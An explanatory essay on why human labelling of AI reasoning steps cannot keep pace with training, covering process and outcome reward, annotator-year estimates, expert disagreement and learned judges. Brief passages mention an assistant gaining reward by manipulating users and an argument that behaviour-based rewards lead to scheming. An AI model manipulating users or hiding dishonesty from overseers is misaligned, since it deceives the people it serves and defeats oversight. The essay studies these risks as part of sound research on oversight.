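# The limits of human labelling for an AI's intermediate thoughts

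## What it means to label an AI's intermediate thoughts

Labelling an AI's intermediate thoughts means judging the steps a system takes towards a result, as well as or instead of the result itself. A label can be as simple as "correct" or "wrong", and it can apply to one line of a worked solution or one command that a software agent sends. Developers collect labels mainly for training, because a system that learns from rewards needs someone or something to decide what to reward. "Thought" here means anything a system produces between receiving a task and finishing it, and does not imply that the system is conscious.

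An AI in training produces far more intermediate thoughts than people can read, and some are in a form people can't read at all. Researchers disagree about what should replace human readers.

### Rewards, rollouts and steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the behavior that earned reward more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. When a language model works on a problem, the rollout includes a trace, which is all the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The trace is divided into steps, and each step can receive one label.

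Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5 dollars. A customer buys four pens and two notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change is due? The answer is 28 dollars. Suppose a model writes:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 24 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 24 = 26 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong, since the sum is 22. An outcome label marks the whole attempt wrong, because 26 is not 28. Step labels mark the first two steps correct and the third wrong, but even in school arithmetic the label for step 4 depends on the labelling rules, because its subtraction is valid for the number from step 3 and its result is still false. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major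 mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect, so step 4 would also be incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so step 4 would get no label. Their labellers could also choose "neutral". The written instructions reserved "positive" for correct steps that moved the solution forward and "neutral" for correct steps that did not, while the paper's main text describes "neutral" as covering ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

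Where one step ends and the next begins is also a choice. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, so the line breaks marked the boundaries. If the model above had written its first three steps on one line, a single "wrong" label would have applied to two correct multiplications.

Outcome reward pays only for the final result, and process reward pays for individual steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey, put both into one notation. The state $s_t$ is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model's rule for choosing that token, and training tries to maximise the expected total reward over a response of at most $H$ tokens:

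$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_1,a_1)+r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r(s_H,a_H)\,\big]$$

Under outcome reward, $r$ is zero at every token except the last, where it equals one score for the complete response. Under process reward, $r$ can be non-zero at the last token of each step, so the total is the sum of the step scores, $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_K$. If correct work scores 1 and wrong work scores 0, the shop attempt scores 0 under outcome reward. Under process reward it scores 1 + 1 + 0, plus a score for step 4 that depends on the rulebook.

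A range of arrangements lies between these two. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines one in which labels arrive only at every $k$-th step. At $k=1$ nearly every step has a label, and once $k$ reaches the length of the task, only the outcome has one.

### Written steps, actions and internal states

People use "thoughts" for three different things, and a human labeller can get at only two of them.

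Written reasoning steps, like the four lines above, are the easiest case, and most research on step labels concerns them.

People can also label the actions of an agent, a system that pursues a task by using tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. Each use of a tool is a tool call. For *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that need several tools, annotators marked three parts of every step: the written thought, the choice of action, and the input passed to the tool. When annotators marked a step incorrect, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. They judged whether each step was a reasonable move towards the final answer. This is a looser standard than whether a sum is correct, since a sensible search query can turn up nothing.

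Internal states are the numbers, or activations, that pass through a neural network while it computes. No labeller can look at a list of activations and mark it right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues noted that people can directly supervise reasoning in natural language, but not repeated computation that happens in activations. They also warned that a written trace does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the activations. A label on a written step therefore applies only to the text, and whether it also reflects on reasoning that is not in words is a separate question.

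### What people do with labels

Most labels go into training a reward model, a second model that learns from labelled examples to predict the label and then scores new outputs without human help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to the deep learning systems of the time. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

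A process reward model applies the same idea to reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If such a model gave the four shop steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.06, mainly because of the third step. Developers can use the score to pick the best of many candidate solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did when they tested their reward models. They can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is a much harder test of the reward model because the model under training adapts to it.

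The label itself can also serve as the reward, without a reward model. This is easy when a program can compare an answer with a key, as it could with the 28 dollars. But Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive", because the systems they had in mind needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

Researchers can also use labels to check a finished system without changing it. For each model they compared, Uesato and colleagues had annotators read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, to estimate the trace error rate, which is the share of correct answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. A sample is enough to estimate such a rate, so checking needs far fewer labels than training.

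### Why label steps at all

When a model is trained only on whether its final answer was right, it takes many attempts to identify which part of the reasoning caused the errors, a problem called credit assignment. On hard problems most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so, as Lightman and colleagues point out, marking one more answer wrong provides little information. A step label shows how much of the reasoning was sound before the first error. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives the same reason for the appeal of step feedback and adds that it can correct an agent that goes wrong midway but still reaches the right answer.

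The shop problem shows how that happens. Suppose the model writes 12 + 10 = 24 and then 50 − 24 = 28. The two mistakes cancel, the answer matches the key, and outcome reward gives both steps full credit. Uesato and colleagues give a real example, a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model correctly answered 12, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". They chose the example because it was bad, but the pattern also appeared in their averages. A model trained on final answers alone had almost the same rate of wrong answers as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but a higher trace error rate (19.8% against 11.4%). The ranges around the two trace figures, which depend on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake, are wide and overlap.

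Later studies report much larger numbers, which need careful interpretation. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 traces from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than current leading systems. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, defined as scoring below 0.8 on the paper's own measure. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, instead reports how often flawed traces reach the right answer. Of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% did. In some of these, the model used a memorised fact that happened to agree with the answer key, and in others it corrected its error.

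A count of flawed steps includes errors that the model goes on to correct, though this kind of self-correction is hardly a fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that had a right answer but a reasoning error, and sorts them by how the error affected the conclusion. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not undermine the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. The sample is small, and human raters in a pilot had disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Still, the result suggests that right answers with a wrong step are common, while right answers reached by luck are much rarer. A labelling scheme that penalized all 24 traces equally would teach a model not to explore or correct itself.

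The hope that step labels would make systems safer rests on discouraging bad reasoning that still earns a reward, rather than on catching arithmetic slips. In mathematics a bad step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also pushes a model towards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this link to be weaker in other domains. Their example is an assistant rewarded for reported user satisfaction, which might earn more reward by manipulating the user. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that rewarding each correct step directly trains the model to reason in a way that humans endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes may reward a process nobody would endorse. OpenAI had evidence only from mathematics, and acknowledged that nobody knew how far its results would apply elsewhere.

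### Too much to read, and too hard to judge

Half of the problem is the number of labels needed. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) sets out how this number grows. With $N$ questions, $n$ attempts at each and $m$ steps per attempt, step labelling takes on the order of $N \times n \times m$ judgements, and outcome labelling takes $N \times n$. Where every question has one known answer, $N$ reference answers are enough, because a program can compare each attempt's answer with the reference. For a thousand questions like the shop problem, with ten attempts at each and four steps per attempt, that means 40,000 step labels, 10,000 outcome labels or 1,000 reference answers. Four steps is very short for a trace. The labels also go out of date because, as Pan and colleagues note, a model in training moves steadily away from the kinds of text on which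 its reward model learned.

The other half is interpretability, whether an outsider can understand a thought well enough to judge it. *The Critical Horizon* observes that the text may be fully readable, but deciding whether a step is valid still takes a human expert or a formal verifier, a program that checks each logical inference. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where anyone with the right instruments can measure a layout's power consumption and area, but approving each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Internal states are harder still to judge because the labeller has no text to read.

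The problems of volume and understanding need different remedies. Hiring more readers helps with volume, but not with thoughts that no reader understands. A tool that translated internal states into plain language would help with understanding, but it would add enormously to the amount of text to read.

Nobody in this debate defends labelling everything by hand. Christiano and colleagues had ruled it out for their own systems in 2017. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, credit human step labels with high quality and a foundational role, and still describe them as "resource-intensive and limited in scale". PRM800K, the large human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues released, covers mathematics problems alone. Five positions compete over what to do instead:

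- People should label a small, well-chosen sample of steps, and a learned judge should extend their verdicts to the rest.
- Machines should make the step labels, for instance by finishing a problem many times from a given step and counting how often the answer comes out right.
- Training should reward results that a program or a person can check, and leave the thoughts alone.
- In long tasks with no checkable answer, an overseer should approve each step when the system proposes it, and later consequences should never enter the reward, as in the method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).
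- All four of these miss the system's motives, because, as Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues, a reward that depends only on outward behaviour cannot separate a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

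## How many thoughts there are, and how many people can label

All five positions accept that people can't label everything, but the size of the shortfall matters. A developer who needs twice as many labels can hire more people, while one who needs a thousand times as many must find another method. One line of arithmetic gives an estimate:

$$\text{annotator-years}=\frac{\text{rollouts}\times\text{steps per rollout}\times\text{seconds per label}}{3{,}600\times\text{working hours a year}}$$

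If a label takes 30 seconds, one person working 2,000 hours a year makes 240,000 labels a year. At that rate, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would take about 3.3 annotator-years (years of one person labelling full-time), and one billion labels would take about 4,170.

The 2,000 hours and the 30 seconds are both assumptions. Thirty seconds looks plausible for school-level competition problems, because in an example record published with PRM800K, a labeller spent 278 seconds on seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each. But one record is weak evidence, and the total is directly proportional to the time per rating. The table varies that time and adds an assumed wage of 25 dollars an hour.

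| Time per label | Annotator-years for 800,000 labels | Annotator-years for one billion labels | Wages for one billion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.1 | 1,390 | $69 million |
| 30 seconds | 3.3 | 4,170 | $208 million |
| 2 minutes | 13.3 | 16,700 | $833 million |
| 16 minutes | 108 | 134,000 | $6.7 billion |

At 30 seconds a label, a set the size of PRM800K would cost about 167,000 dollars in wages, which is cheap. The largest AI companies could afford even the 208 million dollars for a billion labels. Whether human labels cost too much therefore depends heavily on how many a training run needs and how long each one takes, and published figures exist for both.

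### One documented training run

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports the training settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Training consisted of 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts (rollouts) per question, for a total of 5,324,800 rollouts.

The number of steps per rollout is harder to estimate. Zheng and colleagues give averages of 7.1 and 13.4 for two widely used benchmarks of step-by-step solutions. At ten steps per rollout, the DeepSeek run would need 53 million labels, or about 220 annotator-years. But the benchmark solutions are tidy, while a reasoning model's trace also contains false starts and repeated checks. DeepSeek-AI described traces that grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. The next table uses an assumed average of 5,000 tokens per trace,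 with a new step every 50 tokens.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 10,400 | Published |
| Questions per update | 32 | Published |
| Attempts per question | 16 | Published |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million | Product of the three rows above |
| Tokens per trace | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Steps per trace | 100 | Assumed |
| Step labels | 532 million | Rollouts × steps per trace |
| Annotator-years at 30 seconds a label | 2,220 | Labour formula |

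PRM800K would cover 0.15% of those steps.

The assumed step length affects the total labelling time less than it affects the number of labels, because shorter steps take less time to judge. However a trace is divided, an annotator still has to read it. At 240 words a minute, an assumed rate for ordinary prose, and three-quarters of a word per token, a 5,000-token trace takes almost 16 minutes to read. Reading all 5.3 million traces once, without judging anything, would take about 690 annotator-years. Mathematics takes longer to read than prose, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, so some annotators would have needed to know both languages.

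### Longer traces, more attempts, more agents

The quantities in the formula multiply, so doubling both the length of a trace and the number of attempts quadruples the work. Both have grown. DeepSeek-AI first limited traces to 32,768 tokens and, after about 8,200 updates, raised the limit to 65,536, at which point the model's responses became much longer. At the reading speed above, a trace at the original limit takes 1 hour 40 minutes to read, and one at the later limit takes almost three and a half hours.

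Developers also have a reason to collect many attempts at the same question. The method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so it needs more than one. Much smaller projects do the same. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, which comes to 272,000 attempts in one pass. At ten steps each, that is 2.7 million steps, more than three times the size of PRM800K. They labelled 75 solutions by hand, 788 steps in all, to check machine-made labels.

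Agents also add to the count outside training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at one time on its internal platform. If we assume each takes one step a minute, which is probably low for software work, they would take 43 million steps a day, or 54 times the number of labels in PRM800K. Labelling these steps as they happened, at 30 seconds each, would require 15,000 people working at any moment, and a total staff of about 66,000 to cover every hour of the year.

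### How long an expert needs

The figure of 16 minutes a label in the last row of the wage table comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which collected human labels for proofs that leading models of the time had written for recent olympiad problems. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. In total, the work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step.

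The annotators had official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. They were still slow because the rules required detailed checks. When a step invoked a theorem, they had to confirm that its conditions held and that the model had applied it correctly. When a model wrote that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to establish that it did. Checking a single sentence can therefore take a page of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the proofs, took up to 15 minutes to produce a solution, and people took about ten times as long to grade and review one.

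At an assumed expert wage of 100 dollars an hour, each of these labels cost about 27 dollars. Labelling a training run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but on olympiad proofs, would take 13.3 million expert hours, or about 6,660 annotator-years, and 1.3 billion dollars in wages. A rich company could conceivably pay that, but finding 6,660 people who can grade olympiad proofs and keeping them at it for a year would be much harder.

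### Labels go out of date

Suppose a developer found enough labellers and used their labels directly as rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 8,192 traces at a time, learned from them once, and then wrote new ones. A labeller who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 steps needs 50 minutes per trace, so a batch needs about 6,800 hours of labelling. A team of 850 could finish it in an eight-hour day while training paused. At that rate, the run's 650 batches would take 650 working days, or more than two and a half years. Ten times as many labellers would cut the pause to less than an hour per batch, but each batch would still need new labels because the updated model writes new traces.

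A reward model trained on human labels can score new traces, but the traces keep changing as training continues. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the traces lengthened, the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model began to re-examine its own work, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Labels from the beginning of the run would mostly describe short traces with elementary mistakes. A reward model trained on them would have seen few of the long traces it would later have to score, in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. DeepSeek-AI decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the training process.

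Zheng and colleagues also point out that a reward model may classify steps accurately on a fixed test set and still fail when a model in training explores paths unlike those in the set. They recommend continually updating the reward model on the current model's errors. If people supply the labels for those updates, the annotator-years in the formula become a recurring requirement.

Some evidence suggests that an older judge can do badly on newer work. Pandit and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an open process reward model, on finding the first error in a solution. Its score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with solutions from weaker models, to 37.3 on the olympiad proofs. The drop doesn't reflect the judge's age alone, because the olympiad problems were also harder and most had no short answer to check.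 But a developer whose model moves on to harder problems would face both changes at once.

### Steps that few people can judge

Zheng and colleagues argue that the cost of labels is a lesser problem than the limited "cognitive scalability" of human labelling. As tasks progress from elementary mathematics to olympiad problems and long agent plans, they say, checking the intermediate steps becomes "exponentially harder" than generating the final answer. Datasets such as PRM800K treat the labeller's verdict as the truth, but once a model reasons better than its labellers, the labellers accept subtle errors that look right and reject valid steps that they can't follow. A reward model trained on these verdicts would then penalise good reasoning for being too advanced, so the labellers' ability would limit that of any model trained with it.

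The available labelling times fit the direction of this argument. The PRM800K record works out at 40 seconds a label, while the first round of grading the olympiad proofs took almost ten minutes a step. That is a roughly fifteenfold increase, but it compares a single record with a project that used stricter rules, and two points can't show that the growth is exponential. Zheng and colleagues don't provide a measured curve. The claim that labellers would reject valid but unfamiliar reasoning is plausible but harder to test, because a test needs somebody who knows the reasoning is valid.

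The shortage of suitable people is easier to document. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) required the people judging university-level proofs to have a mathematics doctorate or comparable qualifications, as well as expertise in the particular subject. The proofs came from six subjects, including topology and probability. Someone qualified to judge the probability proofs might not be qualified to judge the topology ones, so a project with many labellers can still have too few for a given step.

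Zheng and colleagues suggest that people should manage automated tools instead of labelling unaided. A formal verifier or a program that runs code would check correctness, and people would check intent, which they consider more intuitive. Recent work on formal proofs supports half of this suggestion. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines ten machine-written proofs that OpenAI released in Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. The proofs total 21.6 million bytes. A person needs to read only the separate files that state what each proof claims to establish, which make up 0.263% of the released material by size.

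Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician must still judge whether that statement means what it should. According to OpenAI's records, no human domain expert had done so. In the labour formula, the number of items fell enormously, but each item became more difficult, and checking that a statement matches its intended meaning was far from intuitive. Formal checking also covers only the finished proof. The earlier drafts and abandoned attempts are thoughts too, and most of them never take a form that Lean can check.

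### Experts disagree about where the error is

The formula counts one label per step, as if any qualified person would give the same one. Fang and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators who independently judged 180 model-written answers to textbook exercises. Both had the reference solution and saw each answer already divided into numbered steps. They agreed on whether to accept or reject an answer 89.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77.

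The annotators agreed much less about the steps. When both experts rejected a proof, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 43% to 62%). Their choices were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time and at least two steps apart in the remaining cases.

A disagreement about where the first error occurs can affect the labels of several steps. Suppose one expert finds the first error at step 4 and another finds it at step 7. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect, so the experts give opposite labels to steps 4, 5 and 6. Under Lightman and colleagues' rule, labelling stops at the first error, so the experts contradict each other only on step 4, but the second labels three more steps than the first. A reward model trained on either expert's labels therefore learns partly from that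 expert's temperament.

Projects deal with this by using more than one annotator. Fang and colleagues had a second annotator judge 30% of their sample and sent every accept-or-reject disagreement to a third. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions on a scale from 0 to 7, and discussed any pair of grades more than one point apart. Even with a marking scheme for each problem, grades in the middle of the scale could differ slightly at first, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity in written proofs and to subjective judgement. The experts resolved these differences by discussing them further. Marking 40% of the work twice adds 40% to the labour, before any discussion. In the olympiad project, the three rounds of review added 70% to the grading time.

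Another annotator's opinion settles a dispute when one annotator has missed something, but it helps less when the location of the error is a matter of convention. For example, if a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every step in it may be true, and the mistake is a missing step. *Hard2Verify* instructed annotators to mark the last step of such a proof as incorrect. It would also be reasonable to mark the step that divided the problem into two cases, and a model trained on those labels would be penalized at that step instead.

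## The case for a small human sample and a learned judge

A polling company can estimate the opinions of a whole country from a few thousand interviews, and people can estimate the share of faulty steps in an AI's thoughts in a similar way. If they label 2,400 steps drawn at random, their estimate will fall within about two percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. The margin is the same whether the training run has a million steps or a billion. At 30 seconds a label, the work takes 20 hours.

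A developer can't tell from the overall error rate which steps to reward, so supporters of this position train a judge on the sample and use it to score the steps that nobody read. People still set the standard, but the cost of their labour no longer grows in proportion to the number of steps. The approach also suits tasks that people can't do themselves, as long as they can recognise good work.

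### Learning from comparisons

The modern version of this approach comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained an agent while people compared clips of its behaviour and a reward model learned from their choices. A person could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the pair went unused. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

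A choice between two clips contains no number, so the method needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the total reward that the model predicts for a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

If the two totals are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. Training then minimises a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person chose:

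$$\text{loss}=-\sum\Big[\mu_1\log\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

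In the paper's Atari experiments, people judged at most 0.55% of the agent's behaviour. They made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 time steps, so they saw at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million time steps. At 15 time steps a second, that is about five hours out of about 926.

With 700 human comparisons, agents in simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The best evidence for the method came from a task with no ready-made reward, in which a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

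The researchers had to keep collecting labels throughout training, though. When they collected them only at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

### PRM800K

Six years later, Lightman and colleagues applied the approach to written reasoning on a much larger scale. Their labellers rated each step in solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, as positive, neutral or negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The project collected 1,085,590 labels. After the researchers removed quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

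Labelling stopped at the first wrong step, partly to make the comparison with outcome labels fair. If a solution is correct, every step is right, so step labels and an outcome label carry the same information. If it is wrong, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. The rule also saved labour, because without an answer key a person has to look for a first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

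The researchers chose carefully which solutions to show people. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers compared alternative versions of each step and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. After that, the researchers generated whole solutions, scored them with their current reward model, and showed people the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer. Apart from a few that the automatic answer check had misgraded, each contained a mistake that the reward model had scored too highly. They did this ten times, retraining the reward model between rounds. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, although 73% of the steps were correct.

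The finished reward model scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which slightly penalised long solutions. For example, five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. The scoring rule made little difference to the final result, which stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% when the lowest step score replaced the product or when neutral steps counted as wrong instead of correct.

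That result came from 500 MATH problems held out of training. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the step-trained reward model picked one. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, did clearly worse and was only slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The step-trained model's advantage grew with the number of candidate solutions.

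The outcome model had about ten times as much training data, so a shortage of data can't explain its result. But the two models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome labels gave full credit to right answers with bad reasoning. To separate these effects, the researchers trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions and used the large step-trained judge as the labeller. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, even when the outcome labels came from the same judge and marked a solution correct only if every step passed. In this experiment the learned judge replaced the human labellers, as the position proposes, and its labels were good enough to train other judges. But all of these tests involved choosing among finished solutions, and none used the judge's scores to train the model that wrote them.

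The researchers used the smaller models to measure the benefit of active learning, which means choosing which items people should label. A weak judge scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers filled 80% of each training set with the most convincing wrong answers and 20% with the most convincing solutions that remained. They estimated that this made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate is limited because the labels came from the large judge instead of people, and results from the largest training set fell slightly below the trend. The researchers also tried retraining the weak judge as labels accumulated, as the project had done when collecting the human labels, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

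### How few labels are enough

Later work suggests that a judge of school-level mathematics needs far fewer than 800,000 labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models that could already reason at length to write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. For training examples, they had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels at every step. Those examples involved about 8,000 human labels. The resulting judge scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a conventional judge built on the same base model and trained on about 712,000 labels.

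This approach does save human labelling, but most of the judge's mathematical ability came from the base model. Before this training, the models often repeated themselves endlessly or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, so some of the benefit came from teaching them to deliver a usable verdict. The human step labels still mattered. When the researchers ignored them and kept any check whose final verdict matched the answer key, they had almost twice as many examples but got a substantially worse judge. Training on 65,000 checks also produced a better judge than training on 1,000.

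Active learning can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with several output heads that each estimated whether a step was correct. They requested labels for a solution only if the heads were unsure or disagreed at some step up to the first predicted error. With half the labels, the judge matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions and scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on a random half. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a way of deciding when to ask human annotators, but the labels in the experiments came from another model, QwQ-32B. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works with human labellers, who make different mistakes.

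Removing unreliable labels can help as much as adding new ones. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) discarded steps on which two labelling methods disagreed, then trained a judge on about 5,000 machine-labelled samples. It compared favourably with one trained on about 300,000 unfiltered samples. They used human labels from PRM800K to check the accuracy of the machine labels. In medicine, Zheng and colleagues cite a system that began with around 8,000 human-curated examples and expanded the set automatically.

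### Judges outside mathematics

If a judge trained on mathematics could also assess chemistry or law, one good sample would be enough for every subject. Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of this on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions. The step-trained judge picked a correct answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority vote. But more than half of the questions were mathematics. On the 105 physics and chemistry questions, the step-trained judge got about 11 more right than the outcome model and seven more than majority vote. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

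Learned judges seem to transfer well from mathematics to computer code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), judges trained on mathematics did about as well at selecting programs as judges trained on code, and improved results by 4% on average. The answers the judges selected in the two subjects also resembled each other more than the unselected answers did. The judges may have learned a general pattern of sound reasoning, or only to select a particular style of writing.

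Khalifa and colleagues found that the type of judge matters. Their judge, trained only on mathematics, beat the conventional one by 8% on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems. The conventional judge did substantially worse on physics when choosing among 32 candidate answers, apparently because the extra candidates included wrong answers that it rated highly. But the physics test had only 86 questions.

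Science questions that need specialist knowledge are harder for a learned judge. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) reports that scores from a judge trained mostly on mathematics correlated with correctness on graduate-level science and common-sense questions, though a judge can make many errors even when such a correlation is useful. *GPRM* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter judge scored 0.71 on competition mathematics, 0.67 on college-level questions from many subjects, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on graduate-level science. If these are the shares of answer pairs that the judge ranked correctly, as is usual for such benchmarks, guessing would score 0.50. Much larger judges in the same comparison scored at most 0.59 on the science questions.

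One likely reason is that logic alone can't settle whether a scientific step is right. For example, a chemistry calculation can be logically valid but use the wrong boiling point. *SCI-PRM* (2026) notes that research on step labels is scarce in biomedicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, where reasoning must also fit physical laws and experimental facts. *VersaPRM* (2025) examined the limitations of six mathematics-trained judges on questions from 14 subjects, including law and history. According to Zheng and colleagues, it addressed those limitations by generating training data in many subjects, with mostly automatic labels and a small human check.

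Even within mathematics, transfer from easy to hard problems is incomplete. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a small judge trained only on MATH outscored another judge of the same size on olympiad-level problems. But the other judge scored only about 19 on those problems, compared with 59 on primary-school arithmetic, so outscoring it was a modest achievement.

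Supporters can reply that a sample for each subject would still be affordable. If 8,000 labels were enough in each of 14 subjects, the total would be 112,000, which would take about half an annotator-year at 30 seconds a label. At the 16 minutes a step that olympiad proofs required, it would take about 15 annotator-years. A large company could afford that, but nobody has shown that 8,000 labels would be enough in law or medicine.

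### Faults too rare to sample

A small sample works well for common faults, and much less well for rare ones. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of steps, and people label $n$ steps at random. The chance that all of them miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that number has to fall to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

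The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

| How often the fault occurs | Random labels needed | Time at 30 seconds a label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 step in 1 million | 3 million | 25,000 hours |

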